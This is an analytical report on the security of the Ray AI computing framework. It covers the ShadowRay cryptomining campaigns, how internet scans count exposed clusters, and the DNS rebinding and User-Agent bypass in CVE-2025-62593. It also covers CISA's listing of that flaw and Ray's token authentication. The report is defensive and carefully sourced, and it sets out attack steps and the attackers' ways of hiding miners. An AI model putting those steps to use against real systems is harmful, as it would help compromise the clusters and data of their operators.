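Growth can also lead to stronger security, as it did with Hadoop, an open-source framework for storing and processing large amounts of data. Early versions let anyone submit a job, according to InfoQ. According to ApacheCon (2010), a conference for open-source developers, this kind of openness was acceptable for small teams but not for large corporations, which needed a separate cluster for each type of sensitive information.

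Yahoo, which employed many of Hadoop's developers, had a strong reason to add authentication. In *Plugging the Holes*, O'Malley (2009) explained that shared clusters made Yahoo's staff more productive, used hardware more fully and gave people access to more data. The company also wanted to put customer data on them. If Hadoop could check who its users were, Yahoo could save money by combining work on fewer clusters, without giving everyone access to everything.

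Yahoo's engineers chose Kerberos, a system in which a central server checks a user's identity and issues tickets for particular services. They set out their plans in *Hadoop Security Design* (O'Malley, Zhang and colleagues, October 2009). O'Malley (2010) reported that the work had taken a team of eight about six months, or at most four person-years, and that the result was already running on production clusters. Hadoop therefore had authentication about four years after O'Malley began working on it in January 2006, while Ray's authentication token came nearly eight years after Moritz and colleagues introduced the framework.

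Hadoop's new security had weaknesses of its own. In *Hadoop Security Design?*, Becherer (2010) pointed out that Oozie, a scheduling program, could perform any operation as any user, and that an attacker who obtained a secret key shared among the storage machines could read all the data. Kerberos was also off by default, according to SecurityWeek. Companies later sold many add-ons and special versions of Hadoop with stronger protection.

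Adding Kerberos to large existing clusters was a substantial job. Twitter needed tens of thousands of additional identities for Hadoop's services and thousands more for the programs that used them. Its engineers had to build tools to deliver secret key files to the right machines. Organizing the change across so many machines was a larger burden than the hundreds of extra requests a second to the login servers, which the company handled by adjusting the main server and adding copies.

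The contrast with Ray fits Anderson's argument about who bears the losses. Yahoo helped write Hadoop and ran it on its own data, so a break-in would have harmed it directly. Anyscale had authentication on the Ray clusters it hosted but for years left other operators to protect their own. Two frameworks are too few to establish a general rule, and Yahoo's need to handle customer data may have mattered more than its role as developer. Still, the difference in who bore the losses explains the timing better than growth alone, since both frameworks grew quickly and only Hadoop gained authentication early.

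## Whether operators keep clusters off the internet

Anyscale justified leaving authentication out of Ray on the assumption that operators would keep their clusters on trusted networks. Scans have found at least a few hundred Ray dashboards on the open internet, and attackers have used some of them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords. The scans don't show what share of all Ray clusters is exposed, because they count only the clusters they can reach.

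Download figures don't measure how many Ray clusters are running, so they can't establish whether operators keep clusters off the internet. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* cites about 5 million downloads of Ray's container image by late 2023, but an automated testing system may download the same image thousands of times, and one download can be used to start any number of clusters.

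### How a scan identifies a service

IPv4, the older and still most common system of internet addresses, has about 4.3 billion of them, few enough for a program to try them all. A scan usually has three steps:

1. The scanner tries to open a connection to a chosen port at each address.
2. If something answers, the scanner sends a harmless request, such as one for the home page.
3. It compares the reply with a list of fingerprints, which are details such as a page title, a header or an icon that identify a particular program.

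Companies such as Censys and Shodan continuously scan the internet and offer searchable indexes of the results. Many people who publish counts of exposed services search these indexes instead of running their own scans.

These indexes are incomplete. Durumeric (2025), a founder of Censys, estimates that at any given time Censys covers 98% of IPv4 services on the ten most common ports but only 62% across all 65,000 or so. An index can miss a Ray dashboard if the operator has moved it from port 8265 to an unusual port. Indexes also differ in coverage, and Durumeric found that Censys listed 33% to 170% more live services than its competitors.

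Scans can also overcount. A honeypot, a decoy that imitates a real service to record attacks, can have the same fingerprint as that service. A cloud machine may get a new address each time it restarts and so be counted several times. In August 2026, Censys removed some machines from its count of exposed industrial control systems after a closer look suggested they were not real devices.

Even a correct fingerprint shows only which program is running. To find out whether a Jobs API accepts commands from strangers, a researcher would have to submit a job to somebody else's computer, which could be a crime. Most published figures therefore describe clusters that look open but have not been tested individually.

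### The study of 320,102 services

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) published the broadest academic count in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, an index similar to Shodan, for 15 frameworks for running language models or building applications on them. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 services on the public internet, about 40% of which used unencrypted HTTP.

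They then took a random sample for most of the frameworks and sent requests without logging in. The results varied enormously.

| Framework | Services found | Services sampled | Responded without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80.5%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14.0%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (2.8%) |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 1 (0.5%) |

Ray Serve is Ray's library for making a finished model available at a web address. The researchers looked for its name in the titles of pages on port 8000, while Ray's dashboard and Jobs API are on port 8265. A cluster with an open dashboard would not appear in the study unless it also had such a page, so the figure of 365 is not a count of exposed Ray clusters. The single response out of 188 does not show that Ray's operators are careful, since a server may fail to respond either because it requires a login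 or because it has nothing at the web address the researchers tried.

The total also counts services, not machines. Hou and colleagues found that 6,206 services under one domain name shared just two addresses. They attribute such clusters of services to operators repeatedly copying ready-made templates. A decoy that imitates many services at once could produce a similar pattern.

### A year of Ollama servers

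For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own daily scans from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026. They tried Ollama's usual port at every IPv4 address and counted the addresses that gave a valid reply. They lost three days of data to technical failures.

They found 10,473 exposed addresses on the first day and 16,059 on the last, an increase of 53%. Over the whole year they found 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the final day's count. About a quarter of these appeared on only one day and half on five days or fewer, while a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. Some of this turnover must come from machines that changed address, so the yearly total overstates the number of separate servers.

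Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 Ollama services on April 20, 2025. Five days later, Xu and colleagues found 16,821 addresses on the same port, their highest daily count of the year. Outdated entries in FOFA can't explain most of the gap, because four-fifths of the services that Hou and colleagues sampled responded. FOFA may have listed one address under several domain names, or some networks may have blocked the daily scans, which all came from one location. Because two careful teams got counts that differed by a factor of nine in the same week, a single count of Ray servers deserves little confidence.

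Ollama usually runs on one machine and is not a distributed framework, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to other software. Still, its defaults resemble Ray's. Ollama listens only on localhost when a user installs it directly, but the official Docker instructions make it listen on every address. Many users seem to have exposed it to the public internet by following ordinary instructions.

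Few operators updated their software. The researchers tracked addresses running versions that were exposed to any of five known vulnerabilities. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The share of old versions often fell anyway, because new servers ran newer software. If Ray's operators behave the same way, a new version with better protection will mostly help future clusters.

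### The first ShadowRay campaign

In late March 2024, Oligo published the first report of a large attack on Ray clusters and named the attack ShadowRay. The attackers submitted jobs through exposed dashboards, as any user could.

The earliest sign of the attack dates from September 5, 2023, about twelve weeks before the missing check became public. Oligo Security gives two pieces of evidence for this date. A compromised cluster's job history records a reverse shell, a connection from a hacked machine to the attacker's computer that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. An address linked to the attack had also been accepting connections on the relevant port since that day. The job record is much stronger evidence, since an open port could have had an innocent purpose. The first mining program that Oligo noticed was installed on February 21, 2024.

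Some of the stolen or exposed material was very sensitive:

- Job histories showed that attackers had successfully read the file of password hashes, scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack.
- Some machines held private SSH keys that opened other machines in the same cluster.
- Environment variables contained database passwords and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe.
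- One cluster's KubeRay software had administrator rights over Kubernetes, which could have let an attacker take over programs unrelated to Ray.

Oligo's evidence of theft is strongest for the password hashes and the computing time. For most of the tokens, Oligo showed that an attacker could have read them. It described what the attacker could then have done, such as drain a Stripe account or replace a company's models on Hugging Face, but did not report that anyone had done these things. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities.

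Cryptocurrency mining was the attackers' most visible source of income. Miners usually join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares the rewards. An attacker whose account name appeared on a compromised machine was 148th out of 3,216 in one pool's published ranking.

The number of victims depends on whether one counts servers or clusters. Oligo's headline referred to thousands of compromised servers, the text of its report mentioned hundreds of compromised clusters, and its researchers told TechTarget that they had observed around 500 exposed addresses. These figures can all be true, because a cluster with one public address may contain many machines. But an exposed address is not necessarily compromised, and Oligo did not publish a list that would let others check how many were.

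### Almost a billion dollars

Oligo also estimated that the machines the attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It noted that a machine with GPUs, the chips that do most machine-learning work, could cost as much as $858,480 a year to rent from Amazon, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent

$1,000,000,000 / $858,480 ≈ 1,165

machines for a year, or about 2,000 machines for seven months, the length of time Oligo gave for the attacks. Spread over several hundred clusters, that is only a few machines each, so the number of machines is believable.

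The weakest part of the estimate is the price per machine, which was the top of Amazon's range, even though at least one compromised machine had A6000 chips, which are far cheaper than the best ones. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo put the rental price of a compromised cluster with more than a thousand machines at just over $3 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per machine. At that rate, a billion dollars would pay for about 330,000 machines for a year. Most of the machines in the 2024 attacks had GPUs, so their average price was probably between $3,000 a year and Amazon's top price, but Oligo did not say how many machines it had counted or what kinds they were.

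Even an accurate total would give the rental price of the hardware, not the victims' losses. A mining program might have cost a company little if its cluster sat idle at night, while the theft of one database could have cost it far more than the hardware.

### Anyscale's port checker

Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported malicious activity related to the flaw. This gave other users little reassurance, because the clusters Anyscale hosted already required a login. The day after Oligo's report, Anyscale published *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, in which it released its tool for finding open ports. The tool only checks for exposure and does not block access, although TechTarget called it an authentication tool.

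The Ray project's *ray-open-ports-checker* tests every node's ports from outside the cluster. Its sample output comes from a cluster of 26 nodes, one of which has port 8265 open. The tool displays an instruction to confirm the result and, if it is correct, to shut down the cluster immediately.

Testing from outside is sensible because checking only whether a program listens on 0.0.0.0 would raise many false alarms. Most such programs cannot be reached from the internet, as the Ray project points out. On Kubernetes, though, the checker can miss an exposed cluster because the port numbers inside a container may not match those outside.

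Yao (2024), in *[Core] Add ray check-open-ports cli*, built the check into Ray on April 3, so that operators who knew they needed it could run it without a separate download. Anyscale said it might use the results sent to its server to learn how widespread the problem was. Those results would come mainly from operators cautious enough to run the check, so they would probably understate the number of exposed clusters.

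### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found a second campaign against the same open interface. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute it to a new group that used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

To find clusters that would run their commands, the attackers sent a small job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job told each machine to contact a callback server, which security testers use to check whether a command has run. Any cluster that made contact had run the job. Researchers can't legally perform this test. The attackers in the first campaign had used the same method.

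The attackers then submitted jobs that examined the machine, looked for Amazon credentials and checked how many processors it had. Some of these programs required at least four processors, and later versions required eight. When a job failed, anyone who could open the dashboard could read the error in Ray's logs, so the attackers could correct their code and try again. Because the code contained long explanatory comments and pointless messages, Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote much of it. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the code's style.

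The attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread through a cluster. Ray lets a program list the cluster's working machines and assign a task to any of them, which is useful when a particular machine holds the right data or hardware. The attackers' program listed every machine and assigned a copy of the malicious task to each, so they did not need a second vulnerability or a stolen password. Compromised clusters also sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards, which could help the attackers find more victims.

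The attackers tried to hide the mining. One program measured the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. Other programs ran the miner under the names of ordinary Linux processes and sent its traffic over an encrypted connection on port 443, like normal web browsing. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard made the GPUs look idle, showing 0% use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied.

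Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw attackers running processors at 99% or 100%, which an owner could easily notice. Several groups competed for the same clusters, and the attackers' scripts shut down rival mining programs and blocked their connections. Some machines also had a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic.

As in 2024, the danger went beyond mining. The attackers took a password that gave them full control of a company's production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could also reach 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and training data through another server, but do not show that the attackers copied it.

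Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5 after Oligo reported it, but by November 10 they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on November 17, and they opened another account within two hours. The clusters' ports were still open, so the attackers could submit new jobs that fetched their programs from a new location.

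### The figure of 230,000 servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, and they used charts from Shodan to show how the number had grown. They said that some of these servers were honeypots and that a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, but they did not give the size of either group.

The figure fits poorly with Oligo's earlier numbers. The text compares it with "the few thousand" servers seen during the first campaign, but a chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would imply more than 20,000 servers at the start. Compared with the roughly 500 addresses Oligo mentioned to TechTarget in 2024, it would be about a 460-fold increase in 20 months.

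Other counts are far lower. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 exposed Ray dashboards on March 28, 2024, two days after Oligo's first report. Censys could not tell which versions of Ray they were running. It also recorded a login page on 77% of them, although Ray had no login at the time. Some operators may have put a login in front of the dashboard, which would have kept strangers out, or Censys may have mislabeled the pages.

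Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* gives a figure of more than 5,000 nodes, but it is not a reliable source. It describes the nodes as infected in one place and merely accessible in another, does not identify who counted them, and wrongly states that Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.4.0.

| Date | Source | What was counted | Number |
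|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security, quoted by TechTarget | Exposed addresses | About 500 |
| March 2024 | Censys | Exposed dashboards | 315 |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Exposed servers | More than 230,000 |
| Undated, on the 2025 campaign | Daily Security Review | Accessible or infected nodes | More than 5,000 |

Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the figure of 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025. It reports that about 183,000 addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools a month earlier. However, Censys does not list all 43 tools, so Ray may not have been included.

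The same preview shows exposure growing by about 60% over the next nine months, to 294,000 addresses. If exposed Ray clusters had grown at that rate since March 2024, the 500 addresses would have become about 1,400 by November 2025. The real growth could have been faster, since Ray was becoming more popular, but reaching 230,000 would have taken extraordinary growth. It seems more likely that many of the servers in Shodan's results were decoys, duplicates or other programs that matched the fingerprint.

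Still, the assumption that operators keep Ray on trusted networks is wrong for some operators, even if only a few hundred clusters are exposed. One cluster attacked in 2025 had more than a thousand machines, so its owner was evidently not a hobbyist.

### Evidence from outside Oligo

Lumelsky and Elbaz end their report by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Oligo's security software, so Oligo benefits if the threat looks large. The report's account of how the attacks worked is more trustworthy than its totals, because the account is detailed and includes the attackers' code.

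MITRE includes ShadowRay in its catalog of attack techniques, but the entry relies on Oligo's report and so adds no independent evidence. Toyama (2026), a researcher at another security company, TXOne Networks, reports separate data in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*. TXOne's sensors first recorded attempts to use the open Jobs API in April and May 2024. Attempts were rare until the last quarter of 2025, when the sensors recorded 45 in October, 386 in November and 372 in December.

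Some of these attempts came from the operators of RondoDox, MooBot and KmsdBot, which are established botnets (networks of hijacked machines). This supports Oligo's claim that several groups were attacking Ray. Publicity may have attracted new attackers, since the first attempts in 2024 followed an Oligo report and RondoDox's main wave came in late November, after Oligo's second report. TXOne also sells security products, and its figures count attempts, not successful attacks.

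The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, which has no such product to promote, runs honeypots around the world. They recorded attacks using CVE-2023-48022 on December 23 and 25, 2025, according to entries published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). These independent data confirm that Ray dashboards were exposed and that attackers were trying to use them, but not how many clusters the attackers Oligo reported took over or what the machines were worth.

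A newer honeypot shows how quickly attackers and scanners find this kind of software. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a server they put online for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated nine self-hosted programs, including Ollama, vLLM and MLflow, as well as several commercial AI services. It answered requests with prepared replies and never ran anything it received. A scan that failed to identify the server as a decoy would have counted nine exposed services, though none were real.

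The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most addresses sent a single request, and many belonged to known scanning services. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program meant to steal cloud credentials through LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to different language models. One LiteLLM feature tests a connection by starting whatever program the request specifies, so a caller who can reach it can run code, much as with Ray's Jobs API.

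The program would have searched for about 80 environment variables by name and requested keys from the cloud's metadata service. It would then have hidden the stolen data in LiteLLM's ordinary reply, so an operator who watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. A second version arrived three days later and could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud and search Kubernetes.

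The first probes reached the InferD server within hours, although the researchers had not advertised it. About a quarter of the Ollama addresses that Xu and colleagues found were exposed on only one day, which may have been long enough for an attacker to find them. However, InferD did not imitate Ray, and Hammouchi and Lenzini say that data from one server over eight weeks cannot support claims about the internet as a whole.

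## Whether a private network is protection enough

The clusters in the ShadowRay attacks were open to the internet, against the advice of Ray's developers. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw published in November 2025, also put people who followed that advice at risk. It let a web page use a visitor's browser to submit a job to Ray on the visitor's laptop or elsewhere on a private network.

### How browsers keep websites apart

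A browser runs scripts from strangers' websites on a computer that can also reach localhost and the office network. The main safeguard is the same-origin policy. A script from one origin normally can't read replies from another, so a script on a news site can't read the email open in the next tab. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port at the start of a web address.

The browser's same-origin policy does more to stop scripts from reading replies than from sending requests. A browser will send a simple request to another origin and hide the reply from the script, but an attacker who only wants to run a command doesn't need the reply. For other requests, the browser first sends a preflight, which asks whether the server will accept the real request.

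*0.0.0.0 Day* (Lumelsky, 2024) describes an attack on Ray that used this weakness more than a year before the 2025 flaw became public. On macOS and Linux, a request to the address 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine that sent it. Chrome had a mechanism to stop public websites from contacting private addresses, but its list of those addresses left out 0.0.0.0. Lumelsky started Ray on localhost and opened a malicious link, which gave the simulated attacker control of the machine. The attack worked in Chrome's open-source version, Firefox and Safari.

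Oligo had reported the flaw to the browser makers in April 2024. Google and Apple began to block the address, but Mozilla had no immediate fix for Firefox. The general problem dates back to at least 2006, when a user complained to Mozilla that public websites were attacking a router on the user's internal network. That bug report was still open 18 years later. Lumelsky advised developers to require at least minimal authorization even on localhost, as Jupyter Notebook does with a token it creates by default.

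### Ray's test for a browser

Ray's test for a User-Agent beginning with "Mozilla" applied only to POST and PUT requests, which submit and replace data. In a code comment reprinted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520* (2026), the developers called the test "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass". They believed that a script could not change the header.

The Fetch standard, which describes how browsers make requests, used to forbid scripts from setting the User-Agent header. Brown (2026), in *Intent to Prototype*, explains that the standard dropped this restriction in 2015, but that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, never followed, for reasons related to its older code for cross-origin requests. Firefox and Safari let scripts set the header. Chrome silently discards the script's value, according to *Forbidden request header* on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers.

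Chrome's users were safe from this attack because Chrome did not follow the standard. Brown has proposed changing Chromium to follow it. If Chrome adopts the change, people running old versions of Ray will lose that protection, although Chrome's newer restrictions on access to local networks may still stop the attack.

Besides changing the User-Agent header, the attacker had to make the browser treat Ray as part of the attacker's own site. As Brown notes, a script that sets this header triggers a preflight when it contacts another origin, and the browser sends the real request only if the server's response allows it.

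### How DNS rebinding reaches Ray

DNS, the internet's directory, translates domain names into numerical addresses. The same-origin rule compares names and ignores the addresses behind them. An attacker who controls a domain can therefore change its address without changing its origin:

1. A developer who has Ray running on a laptop opens a page on the attacker's domain, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads a script from it.
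2. The attacker changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1. DNS answers carry an expiry time, and the attacker has set a very short one, so the browser soon looks the domain up again.
3. The script sends a request to the same domain and port as before. The browser now connects to Ray's dashboard on the laptop, but it sees no change of origin and so sends no preflight.
4. The script gives the request a User-Agent that doesn't begin with "Mozilla", and Ray's test lets it through.
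5. Ray runs the command in the request, with all the permissions of the account that started Ray.

OSV's advisory credits Oligo's researcher with the idea of changing the header and Jonathan Leitschuh with adding DNS rebinding and demonstrating the whole attack. Leitschuh got the attack to work several times on a Mac, using different home networks around Seattle, though it could take a few tries.

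After CISA listed the flaw, Saglam advised users to bind the dashboard to localhost. This keeps other people on an office or home network from connecting directly, but it does not protect against a malicious page in the developer's own browser.

The attacker can also point the domain at another private address. Suppose a company runs a shared cluster at 10.0.0.5 and its firewall blocks all traffic from the internet. If an employee who can open the cluster's dashboard visits a malicious page, the browser sends the job from the employee's computer, so the firewall treats it as ordinary internal traffic. The employee doesn't need to have Ray installed or know that the company uses it. But the attacker has to know or guess the cluster's address, which makes this harder than an attack on localhost.

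Port forwarding removes even that difficulty, because an attack aimed at localhost should reach the remote cluster while an engineer is forwarding a port to view its dashboard. Lumelsky pointed out the same danger with TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models.

Operators can block some of these attacks on the network, for instance with a DNS server that does not return private addresses for public domains. According to the advisory, some corporate networks may block DNS rebinding, but probably not many. A developer working from home or a café depends on the local router for this protection.

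### The fix, and the requests it missed

Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, replaced the test with one that checks other headers in addition to the User-Agent. These are the Origin header, which identifies the site a request came from, and headers that begin with "Sec-Fetch". Scripts cannot set any of these added headers. According to *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2021), a proposal by the web standards body W3C, one of the Sec-Fetch headers indicates whether a request came from the same origin or another site.

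After DNS rebinding, the browser treats the attacker's page and Ray as the same origin, so a server that rejected only requests from other sites would still be vulnerable. Rejecting any request with a header that only browsers add is safer. The server can also check the Host header, which contains the domain the browser requested. During the attack this is still the attacker's domain, so a server that expects "localhost" can refuse the request. *Ray CVE-2025-62593*, an analysis by the security firm Resecurity, recommends version 2.52.1, which strengthened the fix further.

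The new test still covered only POST and PUT requests, but Ray's dashboard also accepts DELETE. GCVE's *GHSA-Q5FH-2HC8-F6RQ* (2026) describes how a web page could use DELETE requests to delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, which would take a company's models offline. The page could reach the dashboard through DNS rebinding or from the same network. It didn't have to disguise the User-Agent, because Ray never checked that header on DELETE requests.

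| | CVE-2025-62593 | CVE-2026-27482 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that got through | POST and PUT with a changed User-Agent | DELETE |
| What a web page could do | Run any command | Delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve |
| Could it steal data? | Yes | No |
| Severity score (CVSS 3.1) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Fixed in | 2.52.0 | 2.54.0 |

The more familiar score of 9.4 for the first flaw comes from a newer version of the scoring formula, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.9 in OSV's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026). The difference in impact is still large, because an operator can restart a model server but can't undo the theft of an SSH key or cloud password.

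Both flaws came from trying to recognize browsers. Ray's developers had to anticipate every header a script might change and every method it might use, and they missed one of each. A required token would have blocked both attacks without this guesswork, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token.

### Attempts and confirmed break-ins

The earliest known attempt to exploit CVE-2025-62593 came on November 24, 2025, two days before the CVE record was published. Honeypots run by the security firm Bitsight recorded it, according to Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*. RondoDox's operators scan the internet for vulnerable devices and use them to overwhelm other systems with traffic and to mine cryptocurrency. Between May 2025 and February 2026 they tried 174 vulnerabilities, with a peak of 15,000 attempts in one day. Godinho attributes the early attempt to demonstration code that was available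 before the CVE record.

The operators appear to have misunderstood the flaw. Their requests had a User-Agent that began with "Mozilla", which Ray's old test rejected. They made similar mistakes with other vulnerabilities. For one, the honeypots received only the first of the two requests that the attack needed. By early January 2026 the operators had cut their list from about 40 vulnerabilities to two, and neither was in Ray.

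These attempts also provide little evidence about private networks. A honeypot doesn't browse the web, and RondoDox's servers contacted it directly, as they would any exposed machine. An attacker who can connect directly to Ray doesn't need a browser or DNS rebinding, and can submit a job if nothing authenticates the request. Toyama's sensors at TXOne recorded a wave of RondoDox attempts on Ray in the same month, and TXOne classified them as attacks on the open Jobs API. The two companies may have seen the same requests and filed them under different CVE records.

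CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on August 17, 2026, nearly nine months after the patch, and gave federal civilian agencies until August 20 to fix it. In November 2025 the agency had found only demonstration code, according to its assessment in MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025). Its assessment has presumably changed since then, but it has not said why.

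A listing in CISA's catalog shows that somebody tried to attack a real or imitation system, but not that anybody succeeded. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which sets out the catalog's criteria, counts failed attempts as active exploitation, including attacks on honeypots and on systems that turn out not to be vulnerable. It excludes scanning and demonstration code. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* says the listing confirms that the flaw "is being used in real-world attacks", which is true only in this broad sense.

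The news report *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the security company Aviatrix describing an attacker who broke in through the flaw, moved across a network, stole data and disrupted operations. This is not good evidence of a successful attack, because the passage gives no victim, date or technical evidence and could as easily describe what an attacker might do.

The three-day deadline is not evidence of one either. CISA (2026) introduced a directive in June, BOD 26-04, that ties deadlines to risk. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the rules for a listed flaw that lets an attacker take full control:

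- If the machine is publicly exposed, or attackers can reliably automate the attack, the agency has three days and must also check for signs of a break-in.
- If neither is true, it has 14 days.

CISA judged in 2025 that attackers could not reliably automate this attack. If the agency still thought so in August, the general table would give three days for an exposed server but 14 for a laptop reachable only through its browser. CISA may have revised its assessment, or it may have been thinking mainly of exposed servers.

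Saglam wrote that users of older versions only needed to upgrade. That is right for the attack through a browser. But an exposed cluster running 2.52.0 with the optional token switched off would still accept a job sent directly by a stranger, so an agency could meet CISA's deadline and remain open to this easier attack.

Old versions of Ray can also remain after an upgrade elsewhere. Saglam told users to look for them in container images, automated testing machines, long-running notebooks and the files that lock a project's package versions. A developer whose cluster at work is patched may still have a vulnerable copy in last year's project folder.

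### Colleagues, packages and other people's jobs

A browser is only one way for an attacker to act from inside a private network. Someone who steals a colleague's password or takes over their laptop can connect to Ray as the colleague would. The risk rises with the number of people who have access. If each of n people has an independent probability p of being compromised in a year, the probability that at least one of them is compromised is

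1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, a value invented for illustration, the probability is about 0.5% for a team of five and 18% for 200 people. A private network that was safe enough for a small research group may therefore protect a company poorly, even if the firewall is configured correctly.

A malicious software package can run inside a Ray cluster without connecting to it from outside. A job's runtime environment can list packages for Ray to install, and if an engineer lists one that an attacker has tampered with, the attacker's code runs as part of a legitimate job. That code can read the job's data and request the machine's cloud credentials. Trusted tools do get tampered with in this way. According to Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*, CISA listed a case in 2026, not involving Ray, in which Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems, contained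 malicious code.

On a shared cluster, another tenant's job has similar access. A firewall around the cluster does not block traffic between jobs inside it. The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025) reports that attackers in the second ShadowRay campaign entered through exposed dashboards, then used Ray's own scheduling to reach nodes that did not face the internet. A contractor with permission to submit jobs could have used the same features.

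The evidence for these three routes is weaker than for exposed clusters. All three are technically possible, and attackers use packages against other software, but the evidence includes no confirmed theft from a Ray cluster through a colleague, a package or a tenant. Such attacks would also be harder for outsiders to see. Oligo could find exposed clusters from the internet, but a company that discovers a malicious job on its private cluster may never tell anyone.

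### What is left of the two positions

Anyscale's 2023 argument required the operator to trust everyone who could reach the cluster. An operator can reasonably trust colleagues, but the browser attack means that if they browse the web on machines inside the boundary, an operator who relies on the boundary alone also has to trust every page they open. This is hard to do because nobody can vouch for every advertisement their browsers load.

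Ray's developers evidently knew part of this risk, since they had written a check to block requests from web pages. That check is hard to reconcile with Anyscale's claim that protection belonged outside Ray. No firewall could distinguish a developer's own request to localhost from one sent by a malicious page, so only the browser or Ray could stop the attack.

The critics were therefore right that Ray needed authentication even on a private network. OSV's advisory fairly attributes the flaw to the developers' long-standing decision to omit authentication, since the weak browser test would have mattered much less with it in place. But the known victims of attacks on Ray had clusters exposed to the internet, and no public evidence confirms a successful break-in through CVE-2025-62593. An operator with time for only one precaution should still make the cluster unreachable from the internet.

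A login also does little to stop a malicious package or a hostile tenant, because their code runs in jobs that Ray has already accepted. Limiting the damage requires separate clusters, cloud credentials with few permissions, and restrictions on where jobs can connect. Anyscale and the platform builders had already recommended these measures as part of securing Ray from outside.

Saglam describes isolation and authentication as complementary, "not alternatives to each other". That view fits this evidence better than either side's original position. It is also a concession, because Anyscale was now recommending tokens as a protection that would still work if the browser's safeguards or Ray's own header test failed.

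## What built-in authentication changes

When token authentication is on, every machine in a Ray cluster, and every person or program that connects to it, must have the same secret token. By late November 2026, no released version of Ray had token authentication on by default for clusters of several machines.

### From creation to check

Suppose an operator on a laptop uses Ray's cluster launcher, a tool that rents cloud machines and starts Ray on them. Ray's guide for version 2.61 and Ray's *Token Authentication*, a page for people who work on the framework's code, describe what happens to the token:

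1. The launcher looks for a token on the laptop and creates one if it finds none. It saves the new token as plain text in a hidden folder in the operator's home folder.
2. The launcher copies the token to the head node. The head node copies it to each worker node it starts, including any that the autoscaler adds later.
3. When the operator submits a job, the command-line tool reads the token and puts it in the request's Authorization header, a field that web programs use for credentials.
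4. The head node compares this token with the one the cluster started with. If they match, it accepts the job. If not, it replies with error 401 for a missing token or 403 for a wrong one.

Ray's own processes also attach the token to their messages to one another. Saglam mentions an exception for some traffic within a single machine, such as programs reading from the object store.

The dashboard prompts users to paste in the token, which the browser then keeps in a cookie for up to 30 days. Scripts can't read this cookie, and the browser doesn't send it with requests that other websites start.

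Operators who start each machine by hand have to generate a token and copy it to every node, because the command that starts a head node never creates one. Worker nodes don't create one either, since it couldn't match the cluster's. On a laptop, Ray creates a token when a program starts a new local cluster, so a developer working alone may never have to handle it.

When an administrator turns on authentication for Ray on Kubernetes, KubeRay automatically generates a random token, stores it as a Secret (the Kubernetes object for sensitive values) and gives it to every Ray container. According to Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.5*, each cluster gets its own token, so a token stolen from one cluster won't work on the others.

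Ray checks the token automatically on most messages between its processes, but its developers have to add the check by hand to each new web service. If they forget, that service will be open even on a cluster that has a token.

### When a node and a cluster disagree

In Ray 2.61, a cluster that requires a token rejects any node or user's computer that has the wrong token, no token, or authentication switched off.

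| Cluster | Node or user's computer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a token | Same token | Connects |
| Requires a token | Different token | The cluster rejects it |
| Requires a token | No token | Fails before connecting |
| Requires a token | Authentication off | The cluster rejects it |
| Authentication off | Sends a token | The cluster rejects it |
| Authentication off | Authentication off | Connects without a check |

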